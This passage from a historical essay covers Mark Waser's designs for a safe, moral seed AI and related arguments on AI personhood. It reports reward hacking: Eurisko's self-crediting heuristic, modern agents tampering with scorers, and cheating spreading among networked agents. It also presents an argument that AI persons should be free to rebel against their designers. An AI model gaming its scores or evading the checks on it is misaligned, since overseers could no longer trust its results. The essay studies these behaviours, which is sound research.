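Yampolskiy and Fox would avoid the problem by not building machines that deserve rights. Their machines would be tools, although far more intelligent than their users, and would not want freedom or social status, or feel pain. Yampolskiy and Fox also feared that, because programs are easy to copy, a political system designed for humans could break down if each copy had human-like rights.

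Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath, reached a similar conclusion in the same volume as Waser's paper. She started from nearly the same definition as he did, that ethics is the behaviour that maintains a society. But she argued that because people design both their machines and their moral rules, the moral status of AI is their choice. She thought people could build machines that were moral agents or patients but shouldn't, and that they were obliged not to build AI to which they would have obligations. Defining morality by its social function doesn't settle the dispute, since it can lead to either policy.

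Yudkowsky had a similar reason for calling his AI an "optimization process" instead of a self. In essays from 2008, he wrote that he didn't want the first powerful AI to be a person, because its creators would owe that person so much and could not undo having created them. Waser, however, attributed Yudkowsky's choice to fear.

Waser could reply to all of them that a machine without a self would not be very useful, but the success of systems whose aims come from others has weakened that reply.

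A more recent argument supports Waser's moral claim but not his hope that treating machines as equals is also safe. In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) calls an AI safe if people can rely on it not to act against human interests, and aligned if its goals match theirs. An AI person is an AI with moral standing similar to a human's. He argues that no AI person should be safe and aligned, because any AI person should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, and safe and aligned systems can't do either.

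Schwitzgebel's main example is Klara, the "Artificial Friend" in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, who wants only to serve the girl she belongs to. Klara is happy, and her existence makes nobody unhappy. He still thinks it would be wrong to build her, because her makers left her unable to value herself as an equal. He admits that classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by pleasure and suffering, will probably disagree. To show how much full safety would demand, he imagines a soldier who dies to save a child's life, which may be admirable, and then one who dies to save a child's left hand, which would be a mistake. A fully safe AI person would have to make both sacrifices.

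Like Bryson, Schwitzgebel accepts that we may choose not to create such persons. He would let designers make an AI safe and aligned if they knew it lacked humanlike moral standing. He also allows an exception if a safe and aligned AI person were the only way to save humanity.

Waser wanted a self that was both safe and an equal, so he would need a weaker meaning of "safe". His self could be safe like a decent neighbour who doesn't cheat or attack others but will defend their own interests. People can usually live with such a neighbour because neither side is much stronger than the other. A self-improving machine might not stay evenly matched with people, so Waser wanted an unbreakable rule that no self would want to be without peers.

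## 2014 and after: the design of a safe self and the attempts to build it

A rule against wanting to be without peers is useless if the self can drop it. In *Implementing a Safe "Seed" Self*, Waser tried to prevent this by giving the self a moral aim, enforced by emotions that the self could not rewrite.

The aim is morality in Haidt's sense, and the self would reason from the top down, from that aim to particular decisions. Waser also wanted it to have emotions that work from the bottom up, like the guilt a person may feel immediately after pocketing a lost wallet, without consulting any theory.

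### Emotions that can overrule reasoning

Waser thought that an action's consequences ultimately make it right or wrong. But nobody can reliably predict the future, so he held that fixed rules must often replace calculating the consequences. In people, the moral sense supplies such rules as feelings.

Waser also wanted rules because he distrusted reasoning. He cited the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued that people evolved to deceive themselves so that they could cheat and get away with it. He also cited Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's proposal that human reasoning evolved to support argument and social decisions rather than good individual ones. A very intelligent machine could presumably produce convincing excuses for its actions. Waser concluded that "there must be unbreakable rules", and that the self needed well-designed emotions that could overrule its calculations.

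Waser argued that emotions can do this job because they already do it in people. Most people restrain their appetites most of the time, even when nobody would catch them, and Waser took the evolution of the moral sense as a sign that it is good for us. But evolution keeps whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce, which probably includes hostility to strangers as well as sympathy for neighbours, so a designer would have to choose which traits to copy. Waser named guilt and shame as emotions that save people from greed and addiction, but he did not specify what would trigger them in a machine or how strong they should be.

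Letting emotions always overrule reasoning would keep a self from talking itself into a crime, but it would also prevent the self from using reason to overrule a mistaken feeling. Waser acknowledged that human reasoning is sometimes wiser than the moral sense it overrides. A surgeon, for example, learns to cut into a patient despite a normal horror of injuring people.

### Eurisko and the protected code

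Waser quoted a long passage by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat to show why the self must not be able to rewrite its emotions. The passage is about Eurisko, a program Lenat described in 1983. Eurisko looked for new heuristics, or rules of thumb, and gave each one a score called Worth. One of the first rules it produced soon reached 999, nearly the highest possible score. Lenat's team was excited but could not see why the rule was so good. They eventually found that whenever Eurisko made a promising new conjecture, the rule added its own name to the list of discoverers, so its high score came from discoveries that other rules had made.

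Lenat found this kind of trick very hard to prevent because the rules had full access to Eurisko's code and could alter any safeguard he added. He eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the program could not modify. Another rule classed all machine-written rules as terrible and due for deletion, but by luck it was one of the first that Eurisko deleted.

AI agents still cheat in similar ways. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, recorded cheating in 0.8 percent of runs by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the rate for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8 percent, and lists tampering with the scorer among the forms of cheating.

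Eurisko is good evidence that a self-modifying system needs some code it can't change, but protecting the emotions would not be enough. Suppose a self feels guilt whenever its records show that it has harmed someone. Without changing the guilt, it could stop keeping records, or hand the harmful work to another program and avoid asking how it was done. People can't delete their guilt, but they get around it in much the same way, which Trivers's theory of self-deception helps explain. Waser's builders would therefore also have to protect the perception and memory that feed the emotions, and each added protection would limit how much the self could improve.

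### Scoring an action

Waser also wanted to measure how moral an action is. In a 2011 workshop paper he had tried to quantify eudaimonia, the Greek term for living and doing well. He based the measure on instrumental goals like Omohundro's. Waser listed seven of them:

- self-improvement
- rationality and integrity
- reducing and preventing fraud and "counterfeit utility", meaning false signs of success
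- survival and self-protection
- efficiency in getting and using resources
- community
- reproduction

Five of these correspond to drives on Omohundro's list. Waser left out the drive to preserve one's goals, unless "integrity" covers it, and added community and reproduction. Omohundro used his list to predict what a machine would do for itself, whereas Waser proposed to judge an action by its effect on the same goals in other individuals. Theft scores badly because the victim loses resources, and lying does because the person who believes the lie reasons less well.

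Waser printed no formula. The simplest one that fits his description is a weighted sum, which serves only as an illustration:

M(a) = Σᵢ Σₖ wₖ × dᵢₖ

M(a) is the moral score of action a, dᵢₖ is the change the action makes to goal k for person i, and wₖ is the weight of that goal. The sum runs over all seven goals and over everyone except the one who acts.

Waser expected such a score to explain why political groups disagree about morality. One group might give community a much larger weight in the formula than another does. He also wanted to score types of action by their average effect. The self could then assume that any lie would do the average amount of harm, and lie only when the good it would achieve outweighed that harm. This would give it something close to a rule even when it couldn't foresee the consequences of a particular lie.

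In this sum, small gains to many can outweigh a serious loss to one, as an example with invented numbers shows. Ten households live by a stream, and a self is deciding whether to dump their rubbish in it. Nine households would save a little money, which counts as +2 each for efficiency. The tenth drinks from the stream and would lose 15 on survival. If every weight is 1, the total is 9 × 2 − 15 = 3, so dumping counts as a moral act.

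The obvious correction is to give survival more weight, but whatever the weight, enough small gains will still outweigh one person's ruin. With a weight of 2, the total falls to 18 − 30 = −12, and the self leaves the stream alone. If twenty households stood to save money instead of nine, the total would be 40 − 30 = 10, and the self would dump the rubbish. There is also a problem with using a sum at all. Without the extra weight, the original plan has a total of 3, the same as a plan that gives each of the ten households 0.3.

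The score lacks a measure of justice, which Waser hoped to add in the future along with a measure of diversity. One possibility is a limit on how much any individual may lose, whatever the total. A limit of 10 would rule out the dumping no matter how many households saved money. It might also rule out a quarantine that saved a hundred lives but made one sick man lose his job, so the designers would have to decide when to allow exceptions, a moral question they were supposed to settle by using the score.

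Waser didn't explain how the score would affect the emotions. Under Haidt's definition, the nine households would probably be condemned as selfish, even though what they want is right according to the sum. The self would need to know whether to base its guilt on the definition or the sum.

### What counts as a peer

Waser based the rule about peers on a similar comparison between what is good for an individual and what is good for others. He thought power and efficiency help an individual in almost any situation. Speed and size are less clearly useful, because a fast agent has less time to notice and correct its errors, and a very large mind may have trouble coordinating its parts. But he believed that an individual with no equal in any of these respects causes the community far more trouble than it is worth. His examples were immense corporations, which he described as legally required to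 behave like sociopaths, and governments captured by small groups of selfish people.

The rule has an advantage over a limit on the self's computing power because it applies to what the self wants. A self that wanted more power would look for a way around the limit, but one that disliked being far ahead would presumably slow down or help others catch up.

But Waser did not define "peer". Two superintelligent machines would be each other's peers, so both could obey the rule while humanity fell far behind. A single machine might satisfy it by copying itself. To protect people, the rule would have to mean that no self wants to be far ahead of humans, and a seed AI that obeyed this would have to stop improving at about the point where it became most useful. Somebody else could then overtake it with a machine without the rule.

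Having peers doesn't guarantee good behaviour, either, because equals may copy a cheater rather than band together against it as Waser expected. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied networks of 256 AI agents that could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. In another experiment, 34 percent of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat.

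### Growing a self with parts it may not change

Later in 2014, in *Bootstrapping a Structured Self-Improving & Safe Autopoietic Self*, Waser proposed growing an artificial mind through an enactive approach instead of programming it. Its builders would still have to ensure it matured with a moral sense.

These two requirements conflict. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, repeat an observation from robotics that behaviour becomes more emergent the further it is removed from the designer's influence. Someone who grows a mind accepts this loss of control in return for flexibility. But Waser wanted the builders to settle the moral emotions for good, so their influence over the thing that mattered most to them had to be permanent.

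Maturana and Varela's distinction between a system's components and its organisation helps explain how a system that produces its own parts can have parts it may not change. The organisation is the set of relations that must hold between the components for the system to exist as a unit. A cell constantly replaces its molecules but remains the same cell because the relations between them persist. An autopoietic system therefore has to keep its organisation constant, and Waser could count the moral emotions as part of it.

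In that case, the self would have to keep rebuilding its own guilt. People already do this, because their brains constantly replace the molecules that make guilt possible, and they can't simply decide to stop. But a machine might sometimes rebuild its guilt wrongly, and a self without guilt might see no reason to correct the mistake. Lenat's protected code avoids this risk because Eurisko had no part in making or repairing it. A self with a block of code like that would be partly made by others, and so not strictly autopoietic. Waser used the word loosely enough to allow such a block, and he probably should have accepted one for the sake of safety.

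Schwitzgebel describes an imaginary robot that runs on solar power and moves towards light when its charge is low. Electromagnets hold its modules together, so it falls apart if the power fails. When a part breaks, the robot orders a replacement, scans it on delivery and installs it only if it is compatible. It can even replace a faulty processor if it has spares to run on in the meantime. Schwitzgebel sees no obstacle in principle to building the robot with ordinary tools, and he considers it minimally autopoietic. He answers the objection that it depends on deliveries by pointing out that humans also depend on vitamins they can't make.

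He adds that somebody might send the robot fake parts that look compatible but would ruin it. If the robot's moral emotions were stored in a processor, the most dangerous fake would be one that worked perfectly but lacked those emotions. The robot would need to check each new processor for them before installing it, and the part that did the checking would eventually wear out too.

Froese and Ziemke set a stricter standard for a system to have meanings of its own. They argue that it needs sensors and motors but must also meet two further conditions. The first is constitutive autonomy, which means that the system generates its own identity, as a bacterium does by making its membrane. The second is adaptivity, which means that the system regulates its interactions with the world to keep itself in existence. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low fails the first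 condition, because its body stays intact when the battery runs out. Schwitzgebel's robot comes closer to meeting this condition, because it would fall apart without power.

Waser's self-improving loop could meet the second condition by tracking what it needs to keep running. The first is harder for software to meet, because the computer exists whether or not the loop is running. Schwitzgebel suggests getting around this for a desktop computer by treating the electrical configuration as the system and the hardware as its environment. Froese and Ziemke, however, were mainly interested in explaining natural minds, and they allow that the limits of existing robots might not matter to an engineer, a concession Waser did not make.

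Researchers have modelled self-production in software many times. In *Pathways to autopoiesis*, a computational study from the University of Bristol, unstructured populations of simple automata organise themselves into robust, self-producing structures. Chrystopher Nehaniv and a colleague at the University of Waterloo built a model inspired by dendrites, the branching parts of nerve cells, to ask whether a self-producing system needs a boundary in space. If it doesn't, software has one less condition to meet. But the structures in these models are simulated, and the computer running them doesn't depend on them to keep working.

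In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism, though not necessarily one made of carbon, so it matters to him whether a system actually produces itself or only simulates doing so. He points out that some biological functions, such as digestion and metabolism, need particular materials, so computation alone can't perform them. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely on current paths but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. If Seth is right, the closer Waser came to a truly autopoietic self, the more likely it would be to feel the guilt he gave it. Its builders would then have made a being that could suffer from guilt it couldn't remove, which seems at odds with treating it as an equal.

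### The Independent Core Observer Model

Waser next worked with David Kelley, who had designed a cognitive architecture called the Independent Core Observer Model (ICOM). ICOM attaches emotional values to what it takes in, and a core process observes the result and chooses on that basis. In a 2016 BICA paper, Waser and Kelley proposed using ICOM for a safe and moral motivational system, the part of the 2014 design that most needed building.

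A year later, Kelley and Waser (2017) reported on working software in *Human-like Emotional Responses in a Simplified Independent Core Observer Model System*. They replaced a complicated model of emotions with a simpler one by the psychologist Robert Plutchik. It has eight basic emotions, including joy, fear and disgust, in which guilt and shame, the two Waser had relied on, are mixtures of the basic ones.

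Kelley and Waser deprived the system of input in what they called isolation studies, and found that it preferred any input, even pain, to none. This surprised them, but they thought it made sense for something that has to survive in the real world, and they took it as a sign that they were capturing how human motivation works.

A preference for pain over silence is evidence of a resemblance to people, and people are not always safe. A bored child may break a window just to make something happen, and a powerful machine with the same preference could do a lot of damage. The preference also has little to do with the protections in the 2014 design, because a system can have it with or without a conscience.

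At a Stanford symposium on conscious AI in 2019, Waser was still proposing ways to start a seed AI. In *A Collective Intelligence Research Platform for Cultivating Benevolent "Seed" Artificial Intelligences* (Waser, 2019), he again proposed drawing on many minds at once, as he had in his 2012 plan to crowd-source critical mass.

Kelley and Waser had therefore built an emotional system and observed how it responded to input. Waser does not seem to have published a working version of the seven-goal score, the rule about peers or a self that produces its own parts. No published experiment showed that his moral emotions made a machine safer. A researcher could test this by giving two copies of a self-modifying program the same chances to gain by harming others, protecting the moral emotions in only one copy, and counting how often each took those chances.
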